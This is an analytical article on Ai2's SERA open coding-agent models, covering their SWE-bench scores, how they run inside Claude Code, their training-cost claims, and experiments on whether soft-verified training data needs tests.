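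## The January 2026 release: models, tools and benchmark scores

On 27 January 2026, Ai2 released four models that it had trained on this data, the first in its Open Coding Agents series. Ai2 trained SERA-32B and SERA-8B on output from the larger teacher, GLM-4.6, and SERA-32B-GA and SERA-8B-GA on output from GLM-4.5-Air. All four are Qwen 3 models with further training, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

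### What Ai2 published

Besides about 212,000 general trajectories, Shen and colleagues released separate sets for Django, Sympy and Sphinx, each with 46,000 to 54,000 trajectories. They had enough computing power to train on only 8,000 per project, and published the rest for others to use.

Ai2's information page for the small model, *SERA-8B*, mistakenly lists 200,000 training trajectories for SERA-32B, which is roughly the size of the whole general collection. The correct number is about 25,000. SERA-32B-GA was trained on 16,000 trajectories, and the hosting company Featherless gives the same number in *SERA-32B-GA*.

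The code covers the whole pipeline, from choosing functions to writing the finished training examples. Shen and colleagues include settings for repeating their experiments and scripts for starting the GLM teachers. Users can substitute a closed teacher such as Claude, or replace SWE-agent with the mini-swe-agent scaffold. They can also resume an interrupted run, which is useful because a small share of rollouts (under 1%) stall the teacher, and even one of them can keep a large run from moving on to its next stage.

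The models and code have an Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos*. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell them. But Ai2 describes the models as research artifacts and advises against using them in the real world without significant human oversight, because it did no safety training or filtering. The risks it lists include insecure code, leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in text it reads.

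In early February, Ai2 added SERA-14B, a mid-sized model for users with less hardware, and reissued the training data. The new files are model-agnostic, which makes them easier to use for training models other than Qwen. They also include the verification threshold for each trajectory, so users can apply a stricter filter than Ai2 did without comparing the patches again. Later in the year, Shen and colleagues presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

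### Benchmark scores

The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved at different context lengths. Shen and colleagues measured the scores that have a standard deviation, running each test three times. Most of the other scores come from the teams that built the models.

| Model | Parameters | 32K | 64K | 128K or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 32B | 49.5 ± 1.9 | 54.2 ± 1.4 | – |
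| SERA-32B-GA | 32B | 46.6 ± 0.7 | 51.7 ± 1.1 | – |
| SERA-14B | 14B | 41.7 | – | – |
| SERA-8B | 8B | 31.7 ± 0.9 | – | – |
| SERA-8B-GA | 8B | 31.7 ± 0.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, without this training | 32B | 24.4 | – | – |
| DeepSWE | 32B | 42.2 | – | – |
| FrogBoss-32B | 32B | 35.0 | 54.6 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30B | 45.0 | – | 51.6 (256K) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30B | 37.3 ± 2.0 | 39.7 ± 1.8 | 59.2 (128K) |
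| CWM | 32B | – | – | 53.9 (128K) |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 24B | 50.0 ± 1.3 | 59.1 ± 1.1 | 68.0 (256K) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 110B | 50.5 ± 1.3 | 57.4 ± 0.5 | – |
| GLM-4.6 | 357B | 60.8 | – | – |

At a context length of 32K tokens, training raised the number of issues Qwen3-32B solved from about 122 to about 248 out of 500. The resulting model, SERA-32B, also did better than Qwen3-Coder-30B, Alibaba's coding model of similar size.

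Ai2 calls SERA-32B the best fully open coding agent of its size. In the 32K comparison, it scored seven points higher than DeepSWE, the closest fully open competitor, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be noise. However, the comparison leaves out SWE-Lego, another supervised fine-tuning method from early 2026. Shen and colleagues credit SWE-Lego with state-of-the-art performance elsewhere in their paper, so they needed to compare SERA-32B with it directly to support the claim.

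SERA-32B scores 11 points below GLM-4.6, the teacher model that produced its training data. With a 32K-token context, it matches GLM-4.5-Air, which is more than three times its size and was not its teacher.

SERA-32B, which had a stronger teacher and more training data, scored 2.9 points higher than SERA-32B-GA. When both students had 16,000 second-rollout trajectories, they scored 47.1% and 46.6%, a difference well within the noise. Shen and colleagues say that the weaker teacher's student stops improving beyond a certain amount of data, but their published results for that teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, end at 16,000 trajectories. Among the 8B models, the choice of teacher made no difference.

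Some early press reports gave figures that differ from the paper's. SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 launches family of open-source AI developer agents* (2026) put SERA-8B at 29.4% and SERA-32B at more than 55%, while the paper gives 31.7% and 54.2%. The lower figure for SERA-8B may come from an earlier evaluation.

SERA-8B outperformed Qwen3-32B without further training, a model four times its size. It beat SkyRL-8B by a wider margin. SkyRL-8B has the same Qwen 3-8B base but was trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored only 9.4%, which is consistent with weak models' difficulty learning from their own attempts.

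SERA-14B scored 41.7%, about the same as DeepSWE, which has more than twice as many parameters. Ai2 gives no standard deviation for this result. It was presumably measured at 32K context, like the main results for the other SERA models.

### Why context length changes the ranking

Shen and colleagues delete nothing from an agent's history during evaluation, so an agent has to stop when its history fills the context length, even if it has not finished its task. A longer context length therefore gives an agent more room to read files, run commands and correct its mistakes.

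Some models gain much more from a longer context than others. At 32K, Devstral-Small-2, from the French company Mistral, and SERA-32B are half a point apart, or two to three issues. At 64K, Devstral is 4.9 points ahead, or about 25 issues, which is too large a gap to attribute to noise. FrogBoss-32B, another model based on Qwen3-32B, is 14 points behind SERA-32B at 32K but level with it at 64K.

Shen and colleagues attribute SERA's smaller gain to the 32K limit on its training examples. For the 64K test, they extended the model's context length with YaRN, as SWE-Master did, so SERA-32B had to work with longer histories than any it had trained on. Devstral's developers trained it at longer context lengths.

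The scores at 128K and above are harder to compare. Scaffolds that delete old tool results let an agent take many more steps before it reaches the context limit, which may explain part of GLM-4.7-Flash's rise from 39.7% at 64K to 59.2% at 128K. Devstral's 68.0% at 256K is nine points above its 64K score, but it has no standard deviation, so the gain may not come from context length alone.

Ai2 treats 32K tokens as the main setting because longer histories need more memory. SERA-32B's weights take up about 65 gigabytes, and the smallest GPU Ai2 recommends has 80. The remaining 15 gigabytes or so are mainly for the cache, which stores intermediate results for each token in the history.

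This is a good reason to compare models of the same size at the same context length, but it applies less well to SERA-32B and Devstral-Small-2 because Devstral is smaller. At the same numerical precision, Devstral's weights would take about 49 gigabytes, leaving about twice as much room for the history on the same GPU. Devstral could probably use a longer context than SERA-32B in the same memory, and would then score higher.

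Shen and colleagues write in their abstract, including the ICML version, that SERA matches open-weight models like Devstral-Small-2. This is true only at a context length of 32K, but the abstract does not mention context length.

### Objections on release day

Programmers discussed the release on the forum Hacker News the same day, in the thread *AI2* (publicmatt, 2026). Shen answered some of the objections.

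Ai2 announced that SERA surpassed earlier open-source models of comparable size and context length. The user ahmadyan complained that Ai2 had ignored CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. CWM resolves about 54% of issues in one attempt and 65% with test-time scaling, in which a model attempts each issue several times and a ranking method picks the patch to submit.

Shen replied that the group had allowed one attempt per issue to measure the model's own ability, as other papers do. Test-time scaling makes a model more expensive to run, and the result depends on the ranking method. He added that SERA-32B at 64K beats the single-attempt score that CWM needs 128K to reach.

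Comparing single attempts with single attempts is fair, but "outperforms" is too strong for scores of 54.2% and 53.9%, a difference of one or two issues. SERA-32B did reach about the same score with half the context length, which is an advantage for anyone short of memory. In the reply, Shen did not explain why CWM was missing from the announcement's tables, though the paper's main table includes it.

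Other users pointed out that Meta has not published CWM's training data and allows only research use of its weights. CWM is therefore an open-weight model by Ai2's definition, and SERA-32B could be the best fully open model without beating CWM. Ahmadyan used "open-source" more loosely, to mean any model with public code and weights.

Two users then questioned whether SERA itself is fully open. kevmo314 noted that SERA-32B is a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, so only a subset of its training data is public. lostmsu argued that flipping a single bit in the weights of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and publishing the instructions would also count as "fully open finetuning". He recalled that gpt-oss-20b scores just over 60% on SWE-bench, with fewer parameters than SERA-32B. Shen and colleagues do not include gpt-oss-20b in their table.

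These users are right that nobody outside Alibaba can reproduce SERA-32B from scratch or check how much of the projects in SWE-bench Qwen3-32B had already seen. But their comparison with a flipped bit is exaggerated, because Ai2's data and code account for the whole rise in score from 24.4% to 49.5% at 32K context.

Ai2 has its own language model, Olmo, and publishes its training data. Shen told The AI Economy that the group preferred GLM as the teacher because Z.ai had focused on coding agents, while Olmo is a general-purpose model. The group put performance ahead of openness, as it did when it chose Qwen3-32B as the student.

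Ai2 also made two factual errors about Devstral-Small-2. Its announcement called the model "closed-weight", although Mistral publishes the weights. Kyle Wiggers of Ai2 later confirmed in the thread that Ai2 had corrected this. On the information page for SERA-32B, Ai2 listed Devstral among "much larger models". A user, khimaros, pointed out in *AI2* that Devstral has 24 billion parameters and SERA-32B has 32 billion. Shen promised to fix it, and Ai2's *SERA-32B* now calls Devstral a "frontier open" model.

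The press made similar mistakes. SiliconANGLE also listed Devstral-Small-2 as a closed model. GeekWire's *Ai2 cooks up open source coding agents* put SERA-32B "on par with top closed models", and The Decoder reported that $12,000 of training would match "leading industry models". DevOps.com's *Open source coding agents just got accessible* gives $12,000 as the price of matching Devstral Small 2.

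Mistral released Devstral-Small-2 in December 2025 together with a stronger coding model, Devstral 2, which has 123 billion parameters and scores 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified (Willison, 2025, *Devstral 2*). Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored higher than SERA-32B in spring 2025, and Anthropic had released several stronger models since. On SERA's release day, Dettmers wrote that a model with 32 billion parameters "will not give you frontier performance right now".

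### Running SERA inside Claude Code

The group trained SERA with SWE-agent, but for everyday use Ai2 connected it to Anthropic's Claude Code.

Claude Code normally sends its requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Ai2's program, sera-cli, is a proxy that sends them to a server running SERA instead. The two sides use different message formats and different tools, so the proxy has to translate at every step:

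1. Claude Code sends the conversation so far in Anthropic's format. The proxy converts it to OpenAI's format, which the server running SERA accepts.
2. SERA replies with a call to one of the tools it knows from SWE-agent, either a command line or an editor that can also display files. The proxy converts this into a call to one of Claude Code's tools, which include Read, Edit, Write and Bash. A request to display a file, for example, becomes a call to Read.
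3. The proxy changes the file paths. Every project in the training data was in the same directory, so SERA expects to find the user's project there too. If that directory were `/testbed`, the proxy might change `/testbed/duration.py` to `/home/ana/scheduler/duration.py`.
4. Claude Code runs the tool. The proxy rewrites the result to look as it would in SWE-agent, including the spacing and the layout of directory listings.

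Shen and colleagues report that SERA performs significantly worse with another scaffold, or even with minor changes to the format. They found that it could get stuck in a loop, for example by repeatedly checking an edit that was already correct.

They do not say how much worse, and publish no benchmark score for SERA in Claude Code. SERA's published scores are for the format it was trained on, so it may perform less well through the proxy. Shen and colleagues warn that such problems are hard to notice without tests designed for each scaffold.

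SERA also often calls a submit tool that does not exist in Claude Code. Agents call this tool to finish a task in SWE-agent, whereas a Claude Code agent finishes by stopping its tool calls and replying to the user. The proxy therefore has to handle these calls.

This habit comes from the training data. By default, Ai2's code discards any trajectory in which the teacher did not submit a patch, so every training example ended with a submission unless truncation removed the last steps.

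The proxy can handle the unwanted call, but it cannot change when SERA stops working on a task. After trying SERA in Claude Code, Dettmers's group thought it "a pretty good model for its size", but noticed that it tended to submit a patch after a few rounds of work. This is useful on a benchmark, where each task ends with one patch, but less useful to a developer who wants to discuss a change or ask for several in a row.

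Ai2 offers several ways to run the model. The quickest is through Modal, which rents out cloud GPUs. The first start takes about ten minutes because Modal must download 65 gigabytes of weights. The server shuts down when the user leaves Claude Code, but a team can instead keep one running on Modal and share access to it, or run SERA on its own hardware. Ai2 has not tested the proxy with models other than SERA.

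Ai2's sample command for running SERA-32B on one's own hardware sets the context length to 32,768 tokens, the setting at which the model scored 49.5%. The model reached its better-known score of 54.2% at twice that context length, which requires more memory.

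## What the training costs, from $400 to $12,000

At the release, according to The Decoder, Ai2 put the cost of training a coding agent with its method at $400 to $12,000. The lower sum would match earlier open-source results, and the higher one Devstral-Small-2. Shen and colleagues also quote $2,000 and $9,000. These sums cover both generating the trajectories and training a student on them. The targets are scores on SWE-bench Verified at 32K context:

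| Figure | Agent to match | Its score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | SA-SWE-32B, trained with SkyRL-Agent | 39.4% | Lies between two measured runs |
| $2,000 | DeepSWE | 42.2% | A measured run beat it for less |
| $9,000 | Devstral-Small-2 | 50.0% | Prediction |
| $12,000 | Devstral-Small-2 | 50.0% | Prediction |

Ai2 hopes that replicating a strong agent for "a few hundred dollars" will open up research that only a few well-funded labs could do before. An agent trained at that price scores about 39%, ten points below SERA-32B.

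### The price of one trajectory

Shen and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 GPU costs $2 an hour. A team can run the teacher on its own GPUs, for which Ai2 uses a program called vLLM. At the rate that Dettmers reports, 7,000 trajectories in 19 GPU-days, each one costs

19 × 24 × $2 / 7,000 = $0.13.

Training the student on it adds $0.056, or less than two minutes of GPU time, which brings the total to $0.187.

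The team can also pay Z.ai by the token to run the teacher through its application programming interface (API). To estimate this price, Shen and colleagues counted the tokens in 100 random trajectories from SWE-smith and rescaled them to a 32K context. The average trajectory took 35 calls to the model. Each call resends the whole history, which adds up to about 749,000 repeated tokens, while the model writes only 7,700. Providers store the repeated text and charge much less for it, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it still accounts for 54% of the price of a rollout.

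| Cost per trajectory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (SWE-smith) | GLM-4.5-Air, API | GLM-4.6, API | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated history | $0.225 | $0.023 | $0.082 | – |
| New tool results | $0.073 | $0.005 | $0.015 | – |
| Text the model writes | $0.115 | $0.008 | $0.017 | – |
| Writing the issue | $0.054 | – | – | – |
| All generation | $0.467 | $0.036 | $0.114 | $0.131 |
| Training | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 |
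| Total | $0.523 | $0.092 | $0.170 | $0.187 |

Using GLM-4.5-Air through the API costs half as much as self-hosting it. Shen and colleagues still recommend self-hosting for research, because a provider can change its prices or its model without notice.

The API cost estimates are probably too low for SERA. They use token counts from Claude's trajectories, and GLM-4.5-Air produces longer reasoning. More importantly, they cover only the 35 calls of a single rollout, but every second-rollout trajectory also needs a first rollout and a description. This matters little if a team trains on both trajectories, but a team that trains only on the second, as Ai2 did for SERA-32B, still has to pay for the first. With GLM-4.6, that raises the cost of each training example from $0.170 to at least $0.284.

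### Measured scores and the fitted curve

To find out how scores rise with spending, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on seven amounts of data from GLM-4.5-Air, with three runs for each:

| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, self-hosted | Cost, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% ± 0.8 | $75 | $37 |
| 750 | 36.4% ± 1.3 | $140 | $69 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% ± 1.2 | $280 | $138 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% ± 1.6 | $560 | $275 |
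| 4,200 | 41.8% ± 3.6 | $784 | $386 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% ± 1.2 | $1,382 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% ± 0.7 | $2,987 | $1,469 |

These results support the $400 figure. A curve fitted to them reaches SA-SWE-32B's 39.4% at $352, and the nearest measured runs scored just below that at $280 and just above it at $560. The $2,000 figure is higher than necessary, since the run with 7,400 trajectories beat DeepSWE and cost $1,382.

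The fitted curve is a power law,

y = c − a·x^(−b),

where y is the resolve rate in percent and x is the cost in thousands of dollars. The constant c is the ceiling that the score approaches as spending grows, a sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and b sets how quickly it closes the gap. Solving for x gives the cost of reaching a target score y*:

x* = (a / (c − y*))^(1/b).

Shen and colleagues report a ceiling of about 70% and an average error of 0.4 points, but not the values of a and b. A simple fit to the seven averages, with c fixed at 70, gives a ≈ 27.1 and b ≈ 0.116. Matching Devstral's 50.0% would then cost

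(27.1 / 20)^(1/0.116) ≈ 13.7,

or about $14,000 with self-hosting. If the ceiling is 55% instead, the same procedure gives a ≈ 11.9 and b ≈ 0.243, and the cost rises to about $35,000. Both curves stay within two points of every measured average, so the data can hardly tell them apart.

Scores rise by about 2.5 points on average each time the amount of data doubles. They don't level off within the measured range, so any estimate of the maximum score is almost entirely guesswork.

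A 70% ceiling is also hard to believe with this teacher, because GLM-4.5-Air itself scores 50.5% at this context length and a student model seldom does much better than its teacher. Shen and colleagues call the extrapolation uncertain.

### Predictions for matching Devstral-Small-2

The paper's estimates for matching Devstral range from $6,000 to $49,000, depending on the teacher, the hosting and the part of the paper:

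| Where the estimate appears | Teacher | API | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost charts | GLM-4.6 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost charts | GLM-4.5-Air | $24,000 | $49,000 |
| Appendix on costs | GLM-4.5-Air | $23,000 | $47,000 |
| Appendix on the power law | GLM-4.5-Air | $7,000 | $15,000 |

The introduction gives $9,000 without naming a teacher or a type of hosting. Ai2's $12,000 matches the chart for a self-hosted GLM-4.6.

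The paper gives two estimates, $15,000 and $49,000, for reaching the same score with a self-hosted GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. Different ceilings could explain the gap, since the lower estimate fits a ceiling near 70% and the higher one would follow from a ceiling of about 54%. Even $15,000 is five times the cost of the largest run with this teacher.

The $6,000 estimate for GLM-4.6 through the API looks like a mistake. It is half the self-hosted estimate, but that ratio fits GLM-4.5-Air, which costs $0.092 per trajectory through the API and $0.187 self-hosted. A GLM-4.6 trajectory costs $0.170 through the API, only 9% less than the self-hosted rate, so the estimate should be about $11,000.

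The $12,000 estimate may be too low. The self-hosted rate of $0.187 matches Dettmers's figure for GLM-4.5-Air, but GLM-4.6 is more than three times as large and should cost more to run on one's own GPUs.

SERA-32B scored 49.5%, half a point below Devstral, after training on about 25,000 trajectories, which would cost $4,700 at the self-hosted rate. Most of the predicted $12,000 would therefore go towards a gain smaller than the usual difference between repeated runs. Shen and colleagues publish no cost estimate for 64K context, where Devstral leads by almost five points.

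The SERA paper suggests using the weaker teacher for small budgets. In the self-hosted chart, the two teachers' curves cross at about $2,500, and GLM-4.6, the stronger teacher, has an advantage only above that.

### What SERA-32B cost

Shen and colleagues put the cost of SERA-32B itself at about $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, for data generation and training together. Their own prices suggest a higher total. At the API price for GLM-4.6, the model's 25,224 training trajectories come to

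25,224 × $0.170 ≈ $4,300.

They do not publish this total, which comes from multiplying their figures. Including the first rollouts that these trajectories depended on raises it to about $7,200, excluding the cost of writing the descriptions.

The 40 GPU-days may come from a different calculation. In their comparison with reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues put the cost of matching DeepSWE at 960 GPU-hours, which is also 40 GPU-days, or $1,920. At the self-hosted rate, $1,920 buys about 10,000 trajectories, fewer than half the number used for SERA-32B.

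The $2,000 figure may instead cover training alone. The paper lists the 40 GPU-days among SERA-32B's training settings, and *Open source coding agents just got accessible* describes them as training time on two Nvidia Hopper GPUs, which would take 20 days. At $0.056 per trajectory, training on 25,224 trajectories costs about $1,400, which is much closer to $2,000 than the full total is. Another team would also pay roughly $1,400 to repeat the training, because Ai2 has published the data.

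The discrepancy is smaller for the price of adapting a model to one codebase. Shen and colleagues quote $1,300 for about 8,000 trajectories, which would cost about $1,500 at the self-hosted rate.

### The claims of 26 and 57 times

According to the paper's abstract, SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than earlier methods of generating training data. Shen and colleagues kept both ratios in the ICML 2026 abstract.

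The first ratio compares SERA with SkyRL-Agent. Training SA-SWE-32B took 4,601 hours of H100 time, which costs $9,202 at $2 an hour. SERA reaches the same score for $352:

9,202 / 352 ≈ 26.

This comparison is fairly good because both agents start from Qwen3-32B and the price of a GPU-hour, which applies to both, cancels out. But if the teacher runs on Z.ai's servers, SERA's cost falls to $173 and the ratio rises to 53. DeepSWE took 9,180 GPU-hours, or $18,360. Shen and colleagues put that at only 9.6 times SERA's cost because they use a generous figure of $1,920 for SERA. Judging by the measured runs, about $900 would be enough, which would make the ratio about 20.

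The comparison also leaves out what Z.ai paid to develop the strong coding model that SERA's student learned from, whereas SA-SWE-32B and DeepSWE learned from their own attempts. A team that can download such a teacher for free still saves money. But a lab trying to build the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, and Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may then be the only way forward.

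The second ratio is much weaker. It compares $3,395 for SWE-smith with $60 for SERA to reach a score of 32.6%:

3,395 / 60 ≈ 57.

SWE-smith's score comes from a student based on Qwen 2.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. SERA uses newer models, with Qwen3-32B as the student and GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. The ratio therefore reflects differences in method, student and teacher. Qwen3-32B already resolves 24.4% of the issues without this training, so it had only eight points to gain.

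The teacher model accounts for nearly all the difference in price per trajectory. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16,000 SERA trajectories would cost $8,400 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or $0.52 each, the same as in SWE-smith. SERA's trajectories seem to be better training data, since they led to a higher score in a test with the same student, teacher and number of examples, but the paper does not calculate a cost ratio from that test.

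No run cost as little as $60 either, which would buy about 320 trajectories. The smallest run used 400, cost $75 and scored 33.5%, so the measured results support a ratio of about 45 for the same combination of changes.

SWE-smith's $3,395 is probably too low, so the comparison probably understates SERA's saving. The price per trajectory excludes the cost of running the tests and of the teacher's failed attempts. Only 36% of SWE-smith's attempts succeeded, so each usable trajectory took almost three rollouts. At $0.41 per rollout, a usable trajectory cost about $1.15 before training. SERA keeps nearly all of its rollouts, and this saving does come from the method.

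### Costs outside the estimates

None of the published figures includes the cost of the research that led to the method, such as the work on the abandoned search and editing models. The paper alone draws on 234 evaluation runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, running the group's original 32 GPUs for 30 days would cost about $46,000, nearly four times the top of Ai2's range. Running the later 96 for the same period would cost about $138,000. Salaries would add to these amounts. Schmidt Sciences and the Laude Institute helped fund the work.

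Other groups also supplied the base model, the teachers and the prepared codebases for free.

A team that adopts the method doesn't have to pay these costs again, so the estimates are still useful for planning a training run, though less so for judging the cost of inventing such a method. The figures for SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE also cover only GPU time for training, and leave out salaries, earlier experiments and the machines that ran the sandboxes.

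### Running the finished model

Training is a one-time expense, but a team that hosts its own agent pays for the hardware as long as it uses it. At $2 an hour, keeping one H100 on all the time for SERA-32B costs

24 × 30 × $2 = $1,440

for a 30-day month. Hosting overtakes the $400 training budget after little more than eight days and the $2,000 budget after six weeks. Over a year it comes to about $17,500, more than Ai2's highest estimate for training. If the team switches the GPU on only for eight hours on each of 21 working days, the monthly cost falls to $336.

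Whether this is good value depends on how much the team uses the agent. Suppose ten developers each give it 20 tasks per working day, or 4,200 a month, and each task uses as many tokens as the average trajectory in the paper's estimate. At the API prices above, the monthly bill would be:

| Model and hosting | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| SERA-32B on one H100, working hours only | $336 |
| SERA-32B on one H100, always on | $1,440 |
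| GLM-4.5-Air through the API | $150 |
| GLM-4.6 through the API | $478 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the API | $1,734 |

This assumes one GPU can serve ten developers, who may all use it at the same time. If it can't, a second GPU doubles the hosting cost. The API bill grows only with the number of tasks, so it is even lower for a team that uses the agent less.

In this example, GLM-4.5-Air costs less than half as much as the cheapest way to host SERA-32B and scores about as well at 32K context, so low training costs alone do not make SERA the cheaper choice. A team would need another reason to host its own model, such as keeping its code off a provider's servers or getting better results on its own codebase.

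## Does the training data need to be correct?

SERA's training data is cheap partly because the pipeline runs no tests and keeps nearly every rollout, whether or not the patch works. This saves money only if a student model learns about as much from unchecked trajectories as from checked ones. Shen and colleagues believe it does, and write that comparing patches line by line gives "training data of equal quality to full test-based verification" and that unchecked data works about as well.

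They argue that a weak agent can learn from a trajectory how to read a request, search a codebase and carry out an edit, even if the final patch contains a mistake. In the `parse_duration` example, filtering with a test for "0s" would have discarded the whole trajectory, including its sound steps, because of two bad lines.

### The threshold experiment

Shen and colleagues tested whether stricter checking helps by training Qwen3-32B on second-rollout trajectories from Sera-4.5A-Lite with four thresholds for line-level recall, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. They repeated this with growing amounts of data, up to 7,400 trajectories, and averaged three runs each time. They used only trajectories that fit within 32K tokens, so that truncation could not affect the result.

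Scores did not rise with the threshold and stayed within 2.9 points of each other. If checking mattered, they should have risen. First-rollout trajectories, which have no earlier patch to match, worked about as well as second-rollout ones. A student trained on 7,400 first-rollout trajectories scored 43.9%, compared with 44.0% for one trained on the same number of second-rollout trajectories in the cost experiments.

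This result means that anyone running the pipeline has little reason to discard trajectories with low recall. It is much weaker evidence about whether the training data needs to be correct, because recall only compares one untested patch with another. None of the training sets consisted of patches that had passed tests, so the experiment cannot show how unchecked data compares with test-verified data.

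Ai2 could have made a partial comparison of that kind by running each project's tests on the teacher's patches. It generated the data in the SWE-smith containers, where most of those tests pass, so the results would have separated the patches that broke something from those that did not. They would not have shown whether a patch did what its description asked.

The training sets may also have been more alike than the thresholds suggest. If each threshold is a minimum, the set with a threshold of 0 includes trajectories with high recall as well as low. The more high-recall trajectories it contains, the smaller the difference the experiment could find.

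### Too few runs to show equality

Shen and colleagues compared the thresholds with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and measures how unevenly the ranks fall across the groups. For N scores in groups of size n_i, with rank sums R_i, it computes

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ(R_i² / n_i) − 3(N + 1).

The SERA paper reports H = 7.19 with a p-value of .066. Because the p-value is above the usual threshold of .05, the paper concludes that soft verification performs as well as hard verification.

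That conclusion does not follow. A p-value above .05 means that the data do not clearly show a difference, which is not the same as showing that there is none. With three runs per threshold and the usual standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two thresholds is about

2.78 × 1.2 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.7 points.

Two thresholds with the same average score could therefore still have true scores more than two points apart. That difference would matter, since doubling the amount of data improves a student's score by only about 2.5 points. To support a claim of equality, Shen and colleagues would have had to choose a negligible margin, such as one point, and do enough runs to show that the difference falls within it.

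The reported effect size of .52 also fits poorly with the idea that the threshold makes no difference. The figure can be reproduced from H if the test used 12 scores, three for each of the four thresholds:

(7.19 − 4 + 1) / (12 − 4) = 0.52.

This is a large effect on a scale where the maximum is 1. The p-value of .066 comes from an approximation meant for larger samples. For four groups of three, the exact 5% cutoff for H is about 7.0, so the difference would probably have been significant under an exact test.

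Such a difference would not necessarily favour stricter checking, because the test does not measure direction. Shen and colleagues describe the completely unchecked trajectories as equal to or better than the others. The scores show no benefit from a higher threshold, but there are too few of them to rule out a modest one.

### How much scores vary between runs

Shen and colleagues analysed 78 experimental conditions, with three runs each, to see how much scores varied between runs. The standard deviation within a condition was mostly between 0.5 and 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. Papers on coding agents often report improvements of one to three points from a single run, so many of those improvements could be due to chance.

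As a rule of thumb, they divide the difference between two methods' scores by the typical standard deviation. They treat a result below 1 as noise, a result between 1 and 2 as needing more runs, and a result above 2 as probably a real effect. They estimate that reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about 15 runs per method, a two-point difference about four, and a three-point difference two. They advise readers to focus on differences of more than three points and be sceptical of smaller ones.

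The SERA paper's reading of the threshold experiment does not fit well with its own rule for judging differences. The best and worst of the four groups differ by 2.9 points, or 2.4 times the typical standard deviation. The rule would count that as a probable effect, but the paper lists it as confirming that there is no difference. The rule is too lenient in this case, because comparing the best of four groups with the worst exaggerates the gap. Even so, the experiment cannot rule out a gain of two points, because its method cannot reliably detect a gain of that size.

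### Recall as a substitute for tests

The threshold experiment would be stronger evidence about correctness if patches with high recall were also more likely to work. Shen and colleagues argue that they are, based on 1,036 evaluations of open and closed models on SWE-bench Verified, covering more than 500,000 attempts at individual issues. A model's line-level recall, presumably measured against the developers' own fixes, correlated very strongly with how many issues it resolved. They conclude that recall can stand in for tests and takes less compute and time to calculate.

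Each point in that correlation is a whole evaluation, usually of 500 issues. A strong model tends to reproduce more of the developers' lines and also resolve more issues, so the two averages rise together. Filtering training data by recall is harder, because recall would have to distinguish working patches from broken ones by the same teacher.

In an invented example, model A resolves 30% of issues with an average recall of 0.3, and model B resolves 60% with an average recall of 0.5. Recall ranks the two models correctly. But if working and broken patches have the same average recall within each model, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, recall doesn't help in choosing which of either model's patches to keep.

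The reference patch also differs. On SWE-bench Verified, it is a fix that developers accepted and that passes the tests, so agreement with it is some evidence that a patch works. In Soft Verified Generation, the reference is only the teacher's first attempt.

Researchers who build patch checkers usually measure them on individual attempts, using a statistic called AUC. This is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen working attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 50%. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) compared several checkers on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without special training, reached 75.9%. The paper's own checker, in which a language model searches the codebase for evidence about each patch, reached 81.0%. One earlier checker scored 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Measuring AUC for line-level recall would show whether it can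 tell individual working patches from failed ones.

### Comparisons with tested data

Shen and colleagues provide better evidence in two experiments that compare their data with trajectories that had passed unit tests. Each experiment used the same teacher for both sets of data and Qwen3-32B as the student.

| Training data | Check | Teacher | Trajectories | Context | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
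| SERA | Full overlap | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 32K | 30.0% ± 1.4 |
| SWE-smith | Unit tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 32K | 25.3% ± 0.6 |
| SERA | Full overlap | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5,319 | 64K | 48.5% ± 0.3 |
| BugPilot base mixture | Unit tests | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5,621 | 64K | 49.9% |

SERA's lead of 4.7 points over SWE-smith is too large to be noise. But Qwen3-32B scores 24.4% without any of this training, so training on SWE-smith trajectories barely improved it. The same kind of data works much better on the older Qwen 2.5 model, and Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's developers unintentionally tuned their method to that model. Whatever the cause, SWE-smith is a weak baseline here, so the result is little evidence about tested data in general.

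*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work that led to FrogBoss-32B, provides a stronger comparison. Its base mixture combines bugs from SWE-smith with bugs from R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing real changes to Python projects. It includes only trajectories whose patches passed the tests. SERA's data came within 1.3 points of this mixture, which is well within the usual noise.

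The two setups match only approximately. Sonwane and colleagues used a different scaffold and trained for two passes through the data, while Ai2 used three. Shen and colleagues also say that their training set was about 10% smaller, but they count 198 trajectories that Sonwane and colleagues had set aside for validation, so the real difference is about 5%. Still, this comparison is the best support for SERA's method. Qwen3-32B performed nearly as well when trained on data from a pipeline that runs no tests as when trained on tested data from the same teacher.

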